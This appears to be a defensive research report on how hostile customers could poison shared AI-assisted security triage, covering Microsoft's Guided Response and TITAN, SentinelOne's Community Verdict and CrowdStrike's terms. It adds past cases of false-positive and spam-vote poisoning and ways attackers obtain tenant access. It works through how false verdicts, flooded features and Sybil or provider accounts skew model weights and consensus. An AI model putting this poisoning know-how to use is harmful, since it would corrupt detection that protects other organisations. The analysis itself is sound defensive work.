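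TITAN then spreads these scores through a graph that links organisations, incidents, alerts and the things involved in them. An email sender with no clear score takes on the average score of its neighbours, so one that appears alongside known attack infrastructure starts to look malicious. Scores of 0.9 or above, or 0.1 or below, stay fixed. A false verdict that pushed a score to either limit would therefore also affect neighbouring scores.

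Two features of the graph would reduce the damage. In the published settings, the link between an organisation and its incidents has a tenth the weight of the link between an incident and its alerts, which limits how far an organisation's reputation spreads but not how many grades the organisation can supply. Links also expire, after 12 hours for an internet address and a week for a file, so an attacker would have to keep renewing a false reputation. Microsoft's actual settings differ and are confidential.

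In June 2025 Microsoft connected TITAN to Guided Response, so Copilot now generates triage and containment advice when an incident involves something TITAN has flagged as malicious (Zeevi, 2025, *Introducing TITAN-Powered Recommendations in Security Copilot Guided Response*). TITAN's graph draws on customer feedback and Microsoft's own intelligence. Zeevi reports that the change made triage suggestions more precise in early testing, but gives no figures.

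One customer's verdict can affect others sooner through TITAN, whose scores can change within about an hour, than through the triage model, which is trained weekly. Zeevi describes only advice triggered by malicious scores, which suggests that the main risk with TITAN is false alarms. If a hostile customer managed to give an accounting firm's email address a bad reputation, Copilot might advise other companies to contain the address. Lowering a real attacker's score would remove a warning but not the alert itself.

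Besides advising analysts, TITAN's scores feed Defender's automatic attack disruption, which can take steps such as disabling a user's account before an analyst has looked at the incident. Freitas and Gharib report that disruption was 99% precise, according to customer feedback and expert review. They don't discuss whether a customer might supply false verdicts on purpose.

Microsoft's later work on ranking does consider a related attack. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim describe the software that ranks the incidents in an analyst's Defender queue. It gives more weight to features that are rare across customers, based on 30 days of pooled incidents. They warn that someone could distort the ranking by flooding the pool with a rare feature so that it looks common.

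Under their formula, this might take little flooding. A feature's basic weight is the logarithm of the total number of incidents divided by the number that contain the feature, with one added to each count. If 99 of a million pooled incidents contain the feature, its weight is about 9.2. If an attacker adds 900 more incidents containing it, the pool grows by less than 0.1%, but the weight falls by a quarter, to about 6.9.

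Microsoft's researchers monitor the pool for sudden shifts in how common each feature is, and they can restore an earlier version of the model. They have also built and tested a way for customers to adjust the ranking, but have not switched it on. It would affect only the customer's own queue and could at most double or halve a feature's weight.

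## What do vendors say about training, tenant isolation and weighting?

Few vendors have published a design in as much detail as Microsoft has for Guided Response, so customers usually have to judge a service from its privacy documentation, product pages and contract terms. There, vendors mostly explain who can read a customer's data and whether they train AI models on it, but rarely how far one customer's verdict can change other customers' results. It may also be unclear whether analysts' verdicts count as the "customer data" that the vendor promises to protect.

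### Microsoft's two sharing settings

Security Copilot has two data-sharing settings. One lets Microsoft collect a customer's data and have people review it to check how well the product works. The other lets Microsoft collect and review data to build "Microsoft's security AI model". The second matters more for contamination because one customer's data could help shape a model that other customers use.

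In documentation that still uses the product's former name, Copilot for Security, Microsoft told customers that data sharing was on by default. Administrators saw both sharing settings during setup and could change them then or later. Microsoft would use the data to develop its own security models on top of the general-purpose OpenAI foundation model that underlies the assistant. It promised not to share the data with OpenAI or train the foundation model on it. A hostile customer therefore could not influence the foundation model this way, but could in principle influence the security models.

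The default has since changed for many customers. In November 2025 Microsoft began adding Security Copilot to Microsoft 365 E5, a business subscription that combines office software with security products. It planned to set up eligible tenants automatically from January 2026, and later scheduled a phased rollout between 20 April and 30 June 2026. According to Microsoft's documentation as of April 2026, both sharing settings are off by default in tenants set up this way.

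Those statements cover only the automatic setups. Companies without E5 can buy Security Copilot separately, and a customer that joined under the old default may still be sharing data unless someone has changed the settings.

In *Microsoft Security Copilot*, a consultant's guide from June, Bennett (2026) recommends turning both settings off unless the company has a documented reason to share. This is sensible for protecting confidential data, but it doesn't prevent contamination, because the settings control what leaves a tenant. A hospital that stops sharing will still use whatever models Microsoft builds from other customers' data.

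If many honest customers opt out, the pool could become easier to contaminate, because a hostile customer would want to stay in. Five hostile accounts would make up 0.05% of contributors if 10,000 honest customers also shared data, but 2.4% if only 200 did. Human review might catch some of what the hostile accounts contribute, but Microsoft does not explain how it chooses whose data to use.

Deleting shared data may not undo its influence either. In the older documentation, Microsoft said it kept shared data for 90 days. It gave two deadlines for deleting the shared data of customers who later opt out, 30 days in one place and 180 in another. Bennett gives 180. Neither deadline necessarily applies to a model that Microsoft has already built with the data. If a hostile customer had contributed to that model, deleting the data could remove evidence of the contribution but not its effect.

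### Feedback that the settings may not cover

The sharing settings apply to what Microsoft calls Customer Data, which for Security Copilot means prompts, responses, information the assistant retrieves to answer, pinned items and uploaded files. That list does not include two kinds of feedback.

Users can rate Copilot's answers "Looks right", "Needs improvement" or "Inappropriate". In documentation from June 2026, Microsoft says these ratings go directly to the company and lead to "rapid fixes and model adjustments". According to older documentation, customers had to open a support ticket to stop Microsoft collecting ratings.

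"Model adjustments" could mean retraining a model or only changing its instructions. Microsoft doesn't disclose whether ten ratings from one tenant count as much as ten ratings from ten tenants. It says it releases new features first to invited customers and refines them using their feedback, so each early customer's opinion may carry more weight because there are fewer customers at that stage. Its account of how it evaluates the product covers prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules), but not false ratings.

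The second kind is the grade an analyst gives an incident in Defender. Copilot may retrieve that grade when it answers a question, but the grade is Defender's data. Microsoft says its other security products may share data as their own documentation describes. A company could therefore turn off both Copilot settings, believe it had stopped contributing, and still supply grades that train Guided Response. Microsoft would need to confirm whether this happens.

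### Can a vendor pool verdicts without training on customer data?

SentinelOne can let customers' decisions refine Community Verdict without breaking its promise never to train models on customer data, provided the service only looks up or counts past verdicts. But if the service counts verdicts, one customer can have a great deal of influence.

Suppose the hospital receives an alert about the criminal group's password-stealing program. Twelve other customers have each had one similar alert. Nine confirmed the threat and three dismissed it, so the service reports that 75% of similar alerts were real. The criminal group then uses its own account to dismiss 28 more. If the service counts alerts, the figure drops to 9 out of 40, or 22.5%. If it counts each customer once, it drops only to 9 out of 13, or 69%. The vendor keeps its promise about training either way, but counting alerts lets a single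 customer change the advice from "probably real" to "probably harmless".

SentinelOne has not published its formula, so Community Verdict may work differently. It also can't rely only on counting past verdicts, because SentinelOne trained it on investigations by its managed service, Wayfinder. Wayfinder's analysts investigate customers' alerts, so those investigations must draw on information about customers. SentinelOne may regard its analysts' conclusions as its own data, or the promise may cover the language models behind Purple AI but not Community Verdict.

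SentinelOne's wording leaves open whether it trains Community Verdict on customer data. On its Purple AI page, the company promises in three different wordings never to use customer data to train "models", "Purple AI models" or "shared models". The first seems to rule out training Community Verdict on customer data, while the second might not. The third would allow a model trained for a single customer. In 2025, SentinelOne's *Want to Learn More About Purple AI?* stated that Purple AI "is never trained with customer data", which also leaves the question open.

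A customer can't tell from these pages whether its analysts' verdicts are customer data, whether it can withhold them from the comparison, or whether verdicts from Wayfinder's experts count for more than an unknown customer's. These gaps matter more now that Purple AI needs less supervision. In June 2026, SentinelOne gave all customers access to a feature that investigates threats once they cross a threshold the customer has set, according to SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne turns Purple AI loose to investigate threats on its own* (2026). The feature reaches a conclusion and moves to stop the threat, though analysts can watch and step in. It is unclear whether Community Verdict is part of the evidence it considers.

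### Who owns an alert?

CrowdStrike's terms show why the definition of customer data matters. CrowdStrike calls the data its products generate, including detections, "CrowdStrike Data". If the engineering firm used CrowdStrike, the alert about its contractor would seem to belong to CrowdStrike, even though it describes the firm's laptop. Separate terms for users of CrowdStrike's software also exclude "Threat Actor Data" and "Execution Profile/Metric Data" from the user's own data. Judging by their names, these categories cover information about attackers and how programs run.

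CrowdStrike openly uses data from customers' computers to benefit other customers. A clause reproduced in *Falcon Platform Sample Clauses*, from Law Insider's library of contract texts, lets it use this data to respond to threats against those customers and others, and to improve its products, as long as it doesn't identify the customer to other customers. CrowdStrike lists the same uses in its terms for employees who install its Falcon Prevent antivirus software.

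That condition protects a customer's identity but does not limit its influence. The definitions also leave the status of an analyst's grade unclear, because CrowdStrike's software generates the detection but a customer's employee decides what it means. This may matter less for Charlotte AI's triage, which CrowdStrike trained on verdicts from its own staff. CrowdStrike does recognise the general risk, and its *Five Questions Security Teams Need to Ask to Use Generative AI Responsibly* lists data poisoning alongside customer privacy among the concerns for security teams to raise.

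A strong privacy promise can make contamination harder to deal with. Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, collects data about customers' detections for a service called Collective Insights, removes identifying information, and uses the rest to improve detection "for all clients". A vendor that removes customers' identities before pooling their data can't count each customer once, or later find and delete everything that one hostile account contributed. It could avoid this by replacing each name with a private code, so that it could group a customer's contributions without revealing who the customer was. It is unclear from Recorded Future's description whether it does this.

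### Most promises are about reading

The promises discussed so far mostly concern who can read a customer's data, and Microsoft's are the most detailed. Microsoft says it keeps each customer's Copilot data "logically isolated" from other customers' data, encrypts it, and by default gives nobody access to the database. It has also commissioned or carried out penetration tests.

Microsoft similarly reports that Security Copilot meets the security, availability and confidentiality requirements of SOC 2, a common audit standard for online services. It does not list SOC 2's optional processing integrity category. Even that category would mainly test whether a system processes its inputs correctly, and a system can correctly process a false verdict.

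A promise not to train on customer data limits only one route by which customers can influence detection. Microsoft's commitment about foundation models, for example, protects models with a huge number of users but does not stop Guided Response from learning from customers' grades.

Microsoft makes the clearest promise about influence, which covers the lessons that analysts teach its AI agents. It warns that a malicious or mistaken lesson could poison an agent's memory, so the customer's administrator decides who may give feedback. This protects an organisation only from its own staff, and Microsoft offers no comparable control over what other organisations contribute to Guided Response.

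Some vendors also describe checks on shared verdicts. For example, Palo Alto Networks manually reviews disputed file verdicts, and KnowBe4 says its researchers help check the email threats it shares. These checks could stop many false reports, but neither company promises to limit one customer's influence. Microsoft's researchers disclosed the cap of 1,000 incidents for each combination of pattern and grade in Guided Response. They describe it as a way to save memory, and it does not apply per customer. Publishing it in a research paper also does not oblige Microsoft to keep it.

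Customers' concerns may explain some of this imbalance. In January 2026 a customer asked on a Microsoft forum whether Microsoft's AI would learn from the customer's documents, after seeing a notice that an investigation tool would share data with Security Copilot. A Microsoft employee replied that it would not, and that sharing was off by default. A company can easily imagine its documents leaking, but it is less likely to wonder whether another customer's verdict has affected its alerts, since nothing on the screen would show this.

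In the table, "not disclosed" means that the vendor's material discussed above does not contain the answer. For CrowdStrike and Recorded Future, the comparison covers only the terms and passages described, and their full contracts may include relevant details not covered here.

| Service | What the vendor pools | Default | Opt-out | Use in training | Weighting of feedback | Limit per tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
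| Security Copilot, shared data | Prompts, responses and retrieved information | On in older documentation; off for tenants set up automatically under E5 | Owner settings | Microsoft's security models, but not OpenAI's foundation models | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Security Copilot, ratings | Users' ratings of responses | On | Support ticket, in older documentation | "Model adjustments", not explained | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
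| SentinelOne Community Verdict | Wayfinder's investigations and customers' decisions | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Trained on Wayfinder's investigations; SentinelOne says it never trains on customer data | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| CrowdStrike Falcon | Data from customers' computers | Terms permit pooling | Not in these clauses | Terms allow product development; training not mentioned | Not in these clauses | Not in these clauses |
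| Recorded Future Collective Insights | Anonymised data about detections | Not in this passage | Not in this passage | Improves detection for all clients; training not mentioned | Not in this passage | Not in this passage |

### Questions for a buyer

A vendor can rewrite a product page at any time, so a buyer should try to get the important answers into the contract. The first two questions below are about what the buyer contributes, and the rest are about how other customers could affect the buyer's results.

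- Does "customer data" include the grades our analysts give alerts? If not, who owns the grades, and what may you use them for?
- If we turn off data sharing, what feedback still leaves our tenant?
- Which of the results we see depend on other customers' verdicts, and can we turn those off or view them separately?
- Do you count a customer once, or once for every alert it grades? Does a trial account opened last week count as much as a customer of ten years?
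- What is the most that one customer could change another customer's result? Have you tested this by submitting false verdicts, and may we see the results?
- Can shared verdicts close an alert or block a program without one of our analysts approving it?
- If you discovered a hostile account, could you find and remove everything it had contributed, including its effect on trained models? Would you tell the customers whose alerts it had affected?

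## Has anyone deliberately fed false verdicts or samples into shared detection?

In August 2015 Reuters reported that two former employees of Kaspersky Lab, the Moscow antivirus company, had accused it of spending more than ten years tricking rivals' products into flagging harmless files as malware. The two, who asked for anonymity, named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets and said the activity peaked between 2009 and 2013. Kaspersky Lab denied the accusation. Microsoft has confirmed that someone attacked its antivirus software in much this way in March 2013. Microsoft and Google have also described spammers using false "not spam" reports against their email filters.

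### The accusation against Kaspersky Lab

According to the former employees, company researchers spent weeks or months at a time studying how a rival's software recognised malware. They then took an important program found on many PCs, inserted bad code into it and sent the result anonymously to VirusTotal, which shares samples with antivirus companies. A rival's product would flag the doctored file and, if the original looked similar enough, the original too. The rival's customers might then find the program disabled or deleted.

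The attacker in this account never has to submit a false verdict, because the doctored copy does contain bad code and flagging it is defensible. The mistake happens when the rival's software treats the original as another copy of the same threat.

The former employees said Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies he believed were copying his products. They said Microsoft was a target because many smaller companies followed its verdicts, so a mistake by Microsoft could spread to them. They declined to describe any specific attack in detail.

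Later that month Reuters quoted emails that it said Eugene Kaspersky had written in 2009. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to 'Rub Out' Rival, E-mail Shows*, he accused AVG of poaching staff and wrote of his growing desire "to smack them with their falses". Another email claimed that Kaspersky Lab had used the method in China in 2002 and 2003 and dislodged a market leader. A former employee identified the market leader as Jiangmin. A Chinese expert who had worked with both companies said that Kaspersky Lab faked some detections because Jiangmin had been copying them, and that Jiangmin's customers suffered when it copied the fakes.

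If the emails are genuine, they are evidence of intent but don't confirm that anyone attacked AVG. Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that the emails "may not be legitimate" and that Reuters had obtained them from anonymous sources with a hidden agenda. The account of what happened in China also depends on anonymous sources, and Jiangmin's general manager declined to comment.

Eugene Kaspersky (2015), in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, called the original accusations "complete nonsense" and said his company had been a victim. For several months before November 2012, its laboratory had received altered copies of three legitimate programs: the Steam gaming client, Mail.ru's game centre and Tencent's QQ client. It classified the copies as malicious. The false positives began only when the programs' makers released new versions, which resembled the altered files closely enough for Kaspersky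 Lab's products to flag them. Testing each new detection against a collection of clean files might not have prevented this, because the new versions did not exist yet.

Kaspersky Lab declined to give Reuters copies of the samples, so this account also rests largely on the company's word. Even if Kaspersky Lab was a victim, it could also have been an attacker. However, other companies had investigated the attacks and did not blame it. SecurityWeek quoted Liam O'Murchu, a manager at the antivirus company Symantec, as saying that Symantec had some suspects and "Kaspersky was not one of them". He also said Symantec never found out who was responsible.

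Antivirus companies discussed the attacks privately at a conference in Berlin in October 2013, according to Kaspersky Lab (2015). Eugene Kaspersky wrote that they considered whether another antivirus company might have been responsible, or a malware author learning how to avoid detection, but did not settle on either.

### The attack that Microsoft confirmed

On 7 March 2013 Microsoft's antivirus software started treating three harmless programs as malware: an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson service and a file utility. Jia and Batchelder, who both worked at Microsoft, wrote in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (2013) that this affected hundreds of thousands of customers. A day earlier, they wrote, somebody had supplied Microsoft's automated systems with hundreds of clean files containing fragments of the patterns that antivirus products use to recognise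 malware. The systems classified the files as malicious and produced detections that also matched legitimate software. Microsoft corrected the errors within eight hours.

Dennis Batchelder, Microsoft's antimalware research director, told Reuters that Microsoft learned of the problem when many customers called about the printer software. He said it took him about six hours to work out that the software resembled an altered file Microsoft had already classified as malicious. He told his staff not to look for the culprit because he thought the industry should fix its reliance on trust regardless of who had exploited it. Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to this attack.

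The attacks continued after that day. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, Batchelder and Jia's (2013) slides for the Berlin conference, describes about 300 crafted clean files between 6 March and 12 April, followed by about 2,000 crafted junk files from 29 April onwards. Microsoft had never seen any of them on real computers, but other vendors passed them on and wrote detections for them, and the second batch nearly caused another false positive at Microsoft. Two crafted files reached the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products. A product could have lost marks for correctly ignoring a harmless file in such a set.

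Batchelder and Jia suspected that the attackers were looking for weaknesses to use later against a chosen target. They searched the previous three months for signs that the attackers had already done this and found six suspicious events, none conclusive.

They also looked for false data in telemetry, which customers' computers send to Microsoft automatically. Telemetry is closer to pooled customer feedback than files uploaded to VirusTotal are. They monitored computers that connected through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, and found nothing. But only about one in 100,000 of the computers used Tor. The check would have missed a hostile customer with an ordinary internet connection, although Microsoft also introduced more general monitoring for anomalies in its telemetry.

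AVG and Avast reported doctored files too. AVG's former technology chief, Yuval Ben-Itzhak, told Reuters that batches had arrived about four times a year for about four years, until early 2013. They stopped after AVG built filters to catch them and improved its detection engine. These dates match the former employees' account of Kaspersky Lab's busiest years, but they are equally consistent with another culprit. Avast found altered network drivers in several language versions, and its chief operating officer suspected well-equipped malware writers who "wanted to have some fun". Neither company told Reuters how many customers were affected.

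### Why a false verdict spread between vendors

An attack on one antivirus company could affect others because they copied each other's verdicts. Several people had demonstrated this before the attack on Microsoft.

Kaspersky Lab's *On the way to better testing* describes an experiment in which a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky Lab to flag it as malicious and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it. Kaspersky Lab repeated the test for journalists in January 2010. It created 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging those ten.

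The company acknowledged that some of these detections probably came from overcautious software at other vendors, not from copying. It did not report how many vendors flagged the ten files it had not flagged itself, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. ESET's *Kaspersky, Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) pointed out that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files. An ESET researcher later co-wrote Kaspersky Lab's *Cascading false positives* with Kaspersky Lab's analyst. The paper said that the two agreed on all the major points, including that errors could pass from one vendor to the next and that this biased comparative tests of antivirus products.

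Dr.Web, a Russian competitor of Kaspersky Lab, ran a similar test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told Krebs on Security (2015) that Dr.Web had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and clearly stated that they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files, and a week later half of the antivirus products did, although Dr.Web had never flagged them. If Sharov's account is right, an attacker would not need to supply a false verdict, because other vendors' mistakes could start the spread of false detections.

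The strongest evidence of copying comes from an accident. In March 2010 Panda Security, another antivirus company, published a harmless program that let customers check their connection to its cloud service. Panda deliberately flagged the program so that customers would see a result. According to Panda Security's *Automated false positives*, Kaspersky Lab began detecting it on 20 March as Bredolab, an unrelated family of malware. By mid-May, 14 other scanners were also calling it Bredolab, and two of them had kept Kaspersky Lab's suffix, "djl". Companies that independently mistook the program for malware would be unlikely to choose the same wrong name. Some of the 14 may have shared a detection engine, since antivirus companies licensed their engines to each other.

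Kaspersky Lab blamed product tests for the copying. Testers could not check hundreds of thousands of files individually, so they relied partly on other scanners' verdicts. A vendor that correctly left a file alone could therefore look worse than one that had copied a mistake. Vendors also had too much work, and Panda wrote that they faced tens of thousands of new malware variants every day.

Kurt Wismer, commenting under the Krebs article, made a reasonable case for copying verdicts. He argued that files already classified by a trusted competitor are the least likely to be junk, and that rechecking all of them would defeat the purpose of sharing the work. This works if the competitor examined the file. But if the competitor also copied its verdict, agreement among ten vendors may reflect only one company's judgement.

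The same thing could happen among customers of a single vendor. Suppose Community Verdict shows a hospital's analyst that most other customers dismissed similar alerts, and she dismisses hers because of that. If the service then counts her decision as an independent vote, the next customer will see a stronger consensus based on no new evidence. A hostile customer would need to supply only the first few dismissals. Guided Response could have a similar problem if analysts accept its suggested grades and Microsoft trains the next model on them. Either vendor could prevent this by giving less weight to verdicts that followed its own advice.

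Security executives told Reuters that false positives had become much less of a problem by 2015, partly because vendors had grown less willing to accept competitors' verdicts without checking. Virus Bulletin's *VirusTotal project aims to remediate false positives* (2015) reported that VirusTotal had started a project to correct false detections of large software makers' files. VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) announced that companies would have to contribute a scanner to receive other vendors' results. The rule made it harder to use the pool without contributing, but would not by itself stop a contributor from copying other vendors' verdicts.

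Someone can poison a shared collection without making harmless software look malicious. In the VirusTotal case recorded by AVID, some of the altered ransomware files could not run, so blocking them does customers no direct harm. But a model trained on many such files might learn to recognise the marks left by the altering tool instead of the behaviour of ransomware. It is unclear whether this was an attack, because a researcher testing the tool could have left the same traces.

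### False votes from email users

Email users can report whether a message is spam, which is closer to an analyst's verdict than uploading a file is. In June 2010, Microsoft announced that it was suing Boris Mizhen and others over what it believed was one of the largest spam attacks ever on Hotmail, its email service (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). Microsoft (2010) alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate so that the filter would let it through.

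MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* reports that, according to the complaint, the defendants moved up to 200,000 of their own messages a day from junk folders to inboxes. If they had spread these moves evenly across two million accounts, each account would have voted about once every ten days, so a limit on votes per account would hardly have affected them. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) reports that an associate of Mizhen claimed the messages could not be spam because many users had moved them to their inboxes. These are Microsoft's allegations in a lawsuit, and the published reports don't explain how the company discovered the scheme.

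Some spammers used stolen accounts instead of creating new ones. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes networks of compromised webmail accounts that voted "not spam" on incoming spam, a practice it calls "vote gaming". The researchers studied four months of votes at a large email provider. The false votes caused the filter to treat spam as legitimate, so the computers sending it could continue for longer. According to the paper, existing methods could not detect these attacks, so the researchers developed one that looks for groups of compromised accounts.

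Google has also reported attempts on Gmail. Elie Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift the filter in their favour. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but did not report whether any succeeded or how much additional spam reached users.

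Bursztein also described people using feedback to harm legitimate services. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan tried to damage the CNN app's ranking by leaving thousands of one-star reviews, and he found a black-market post about using Google's systems against a competitor. A company that wanted an antivirus vendor to block its rival's bookkeeping program would have much the same motive, though neither example involved security verdicts.

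The cases differ in how well outsiders can check them:

| Episode | Basis for the claim | Reported harm | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged Kaspersky Lab campaign, mainly 2009–2013 | Two anonymous former employees, and emails whose authenticity the company questioned | Rivals' products disabled or deleted harmless files | Former employees spoke to Reuters |
| Altered Steam, Mail.ru and QQ files, 2012 | Kaspersky Lab's own account | False positives on the real programs; number of customers not given | Products flagged new versions of the programs |
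| Crafted files sent to Microsoft, 2013 | Microsoft researchers' own account | Hundreds of thousands of customers affected | Customers called to complain |
| False votes at Hotmail, 2010 | Microsoft's lawsuit | Large quantities of spam sent to users | Not explained |
| Vote gaming by stolen accounts, 2011 | Research on four months of votes at a large provider | Spammers could keep sending for longer | Analysis of voting data |
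| False votes at Gmail, 2017–2018 | Google researcher's account | Not given | Google observed bulk "not spam" reports |

The antivirus attacks in the table all produced false alarms, while the email attacks tried to hide spam. This difference may reflect which attacks get noticed more than which ones attackers prefer, because people can see and report spam they receive, but customers don't see a malware alert that has been suppressed.

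## How could an attacker get a say in the pool?

The spammers in the Hotmail case only needed free email accounts. An attacker who wants to submit false verdicts to a security vendor usually needs access to a tenant. Criminals already get it by starting free trials, buying licences in other companies' names, stealing customers' logins and offering employees money. In the cases that vendors have made public, the criminals used this access to test malware, store stolen data or look for information. The vendors did not report anyone using it to poison pooled verdicts.

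Public cases are scarce, partly because vendors don't like to discuss attacks on themselves. SentinelOne's *Top Tier Target*, published in April 2025, calls the subject "practically taboo". Uren (2025), in *Security Vendors Are Constantly Being Attacked*, could not remember a security company describing the range of threats it faced in such detail before.

An attacker's options depend on which part of the product they reach. An EDR product has an agent, the program installed on each computer, and a console, where analysts read alerts and change settings. An attacker with console access may be able to grade alerts. One with only a copy of the agent can stage suspicious events on a computer, but other people decide what those events mean.

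Most of the documented demand for access to security products is for testing. Leaked messages from Black Basta, a ransomware gang, show that its members tested products from SentinelOne, CrowdStrike, Carbon Black and Palo Alto Networks before launching attacks. SentinelOne also describes sellers who offer "EDR Testing-as-a-Service", which lets criminals adjust their malware in semi-private environments without exposing it. Someone trying to poison a pool would instead have to let the vendor see the program, or something like it. The market for testing is therefore weak evidence that criminals want to poison pools, though it makes access easier to buy.

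### Free trials

Huntress sells an EDR service in which its own analysts investigate customers' alerts. In September 2025 Huntress described an attacker who saw one of its advertisements while looking up Bitdefender, a competing product, and started a trial. The attacker installed the agent on a computer they were using for attacks. Malware on it triggered alerts, and Huntress's analysts recognised the computer's name from several earlier incidents. The analysts removed the agent 84 minutes after the attacker installed it.

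The attacker was careless, and a new computer with a new name would probably have escaped notice for longer. But staging events under a managed service is still risky, because the vendor's analysts look at the computer doing the staging. In this case, Huntress saw about three months of the attacker's browsing history, and its follow-up searches found another 20 compromised user accounts.

*Someone Else's SIEM* (Hammond, Pham and Levy, 2026) describes an intruder who opened a trial of Elastic Cloud, a service for collecting and searching security logs, on 28 January 2026 to store details of computers they had broken into. The trial held records of about 216 computers, and the intruder spent roughly four hours sorting through them over seven days. It was still running on 7 February. Elastic closed it after Huntress reported the abuse and before Huntress published its account on 6 March.

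The intruder had signed up with a throwaway email address made of eight random letters. Elastic found several other trials with disposable addresses in the same format, and more than one of the random strings also appeared in the web addresses of the intruder's other tools. One party probably ran all the trials, which would make them Sybil accounts, meaning accounts that look independent but belong to the same party. The intruder did not seem interested in verdicts, but opening several accounts evidently took little effort.

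Hammond and colleagues also noticed four computers in the data that looked like the intruder's own test machines. The machines had random eight-letter names, identical virtual hardware and the same invented serial number. A vendor could look for similar traces in a tenant whose verdicts seemed odd, although a more careful attacker would vary these details.

Attackers can also install trial software on victims' computers. CSO Online's *'EDR-on-EDR Violence'* reports tests in which researchers Ezra Woods and Mike Manrod used one vendor's trial product to disable another's on a computer where they already had administrator rights. In a test involving ESET, a copy they controlled took over from the legitimate installation. The evidence that criminals do this is thin and comes mainly from another researcher's post on X. If they do, a trial tenant could contain a real company's computers, which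 would make the attacker look more like an ordinary customer.

### Licences in another company's name

A paid account looks more trustworthy than a trial account. SentinelOne says the ransomware group Nitrogen buys official licences for EDR and other security products by impersonating real companies, using lookalike web domains and forged email addresses. It usually approaches small resellers that do little to check who their customers are. To the vendor, the group then looks like a legitimate business that came through a legitimate seller.

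Each additional account requires another convincing company, so this method is slower than opening trials. SentinelOne does not report what Nitrogen paid, how many licences it obtained or how long it kept them. It says the purpose was to test, evade and possibly disable the products.

SentinelOne has responded by having the staff who deal with resellers and customers look for questionable licence requests, unusual behaviour by resellers and details that don't match, such as a company's name and its web domain. Software can score requests for the same signs and block some before the applicant gets an account. SentinelOne also watches for unusual console logins and for agents installed with leaked credentials, and cuts them off from its platform. It keeps some of its methods secret, which is reasonable, and publishes no figures on how many bad requests get through.

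These checks focus on who should have access to the software. SentinelOne does not mention any further test that a new customer must pass before its decisions can influence Community Verdict.

### A real customer's account

An attacker can avoid screening by using the account of a customer who has already passed it. Criminals cheaply trade large collections of logins stolen by malware, and one of these may open a customer's security console if an employee has reused a password. SentinelOne describes forums, and increasingly private messaging groups, where people sell and rent access to such consoles.

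According to SentinelOne, an intruder in the console can disable protections, change the configuration or suppress detections. The company does not identify a victim or mention intruders changing verdicts. An intruder with an analyst's permissions could presumably change them, because grading alerts is part of an analyst's job.

However, an intruder who is robbing the hospital would have little reason to do this. It is simpler to add an exclusion, which tells the software to ignore a particular program. An exclusion normally applies only to that tenant, and if it prevents the alert, no verdict reaches the pool. To affect other customers, the intruder would have to let the alert appear and then mark it as a false positive, which would leave a record in the hospital's queue for its own analysts to find.

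An intruder may also add computers to a customer's tenant without a console login. In November 2024 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research team, described an extortion case in which the attacker had bought access to a client's network. Investigators found two computers that did not belong to the client. Both had the agent for Cortex XDR, Palo Alto Networks' detection product, installed, and the attacker was using them to test a tool for disabling EDR software. The security company Anvilogic adds in its summary of the case that the machines were connected to the victim's own Cortex XDR tenant.

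Any alerts from those machines would have looked to the vendor like an established customer's. But Unit 42 gives no sign that the attacker could grade alerts, and the purpose was plainly product testing. *TA Phone Home* (Thomas, Cruz and Dinh, 2025), a conference paper on the same case, also notes that the agent was an old version, which makes the test less informative about current ones.

The attempt backfired, much as the Huntress trial did. Through the connection, Unit 42's investigators could see the attacker's files, including several copies of the tool and videos demonstrating it. The files led them to a man who they believe, with moderate confidence, sold the tool, possibly with others. They could not establish that he had carried out the extortion attack.

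### Service providers

Many small companies pay an outside firm to manage their computers and security. An employee of that firm may have access to dozens of customers' tenants, so an attacker who stole the employee's login could reach all of them.

A flaw in a product that is not a security console recently gave attackers the same kind of reach. In August 2026 N-able disclosed the flaw in N-central, its product for managing customers' computers remotely, and Huntress (2026) reported that attackers were exploiting it. They could become administrators without a password and then control the computers of a provider's customers, including the servers that manage logins for whole networks. N-central does not collect verdicts on alerts, so the attackers would have needed another way to influence a pool.

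Counting each customer once offers less protection when a service provider's account can act in many customers' tenants. In the earlier example, a hostile account that dismissed 28 alerts only reduced the share of confirmed threats from 75% to 69% under that method. If the dismissals had come from a provider's account instead, one in each of 28 customers' tenants, the service would have counted 28 customers and the share would have fallen to 22.5%.

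The pool could also receive 28 votes from one honest mistake, if the provider's analyst misjudges the program and applies the same decision to every tenant. A vendor would have to know which tenants share a provider to recognise those votes as a single opinion.

### Insiders at customers and insiders at vendors

Bribing a customer's employee gives an attacker access to one real tenant. SentinelOne reports that criminal groups have offered more than $20,000 to employees of companies they were targeting. In November 2025 Unit 42 found the hacking group Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters advertising on Telegram for insiders at retailers, hotels, insurers, telecoms companies and others. Groups like this want to break into the employer. An attacker who only wanted a vote in a shared pool might get one through a free trial, so $20,000 would be a lot to pay unless the vendor gives an established customer's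 verdicts much more weight.

An insider at the vendor could be far more useful to an attacker. CrowdStrike's own analysts wrote the grades that Charlotte AI learned from, so a corrupt analyst on that team could enter a false grade with an expert's authority. An insider who writes detection rules might not need the grades. This would not strictly be contamination, because the false input would not come from a tenant, but the hospital would miss the same program.

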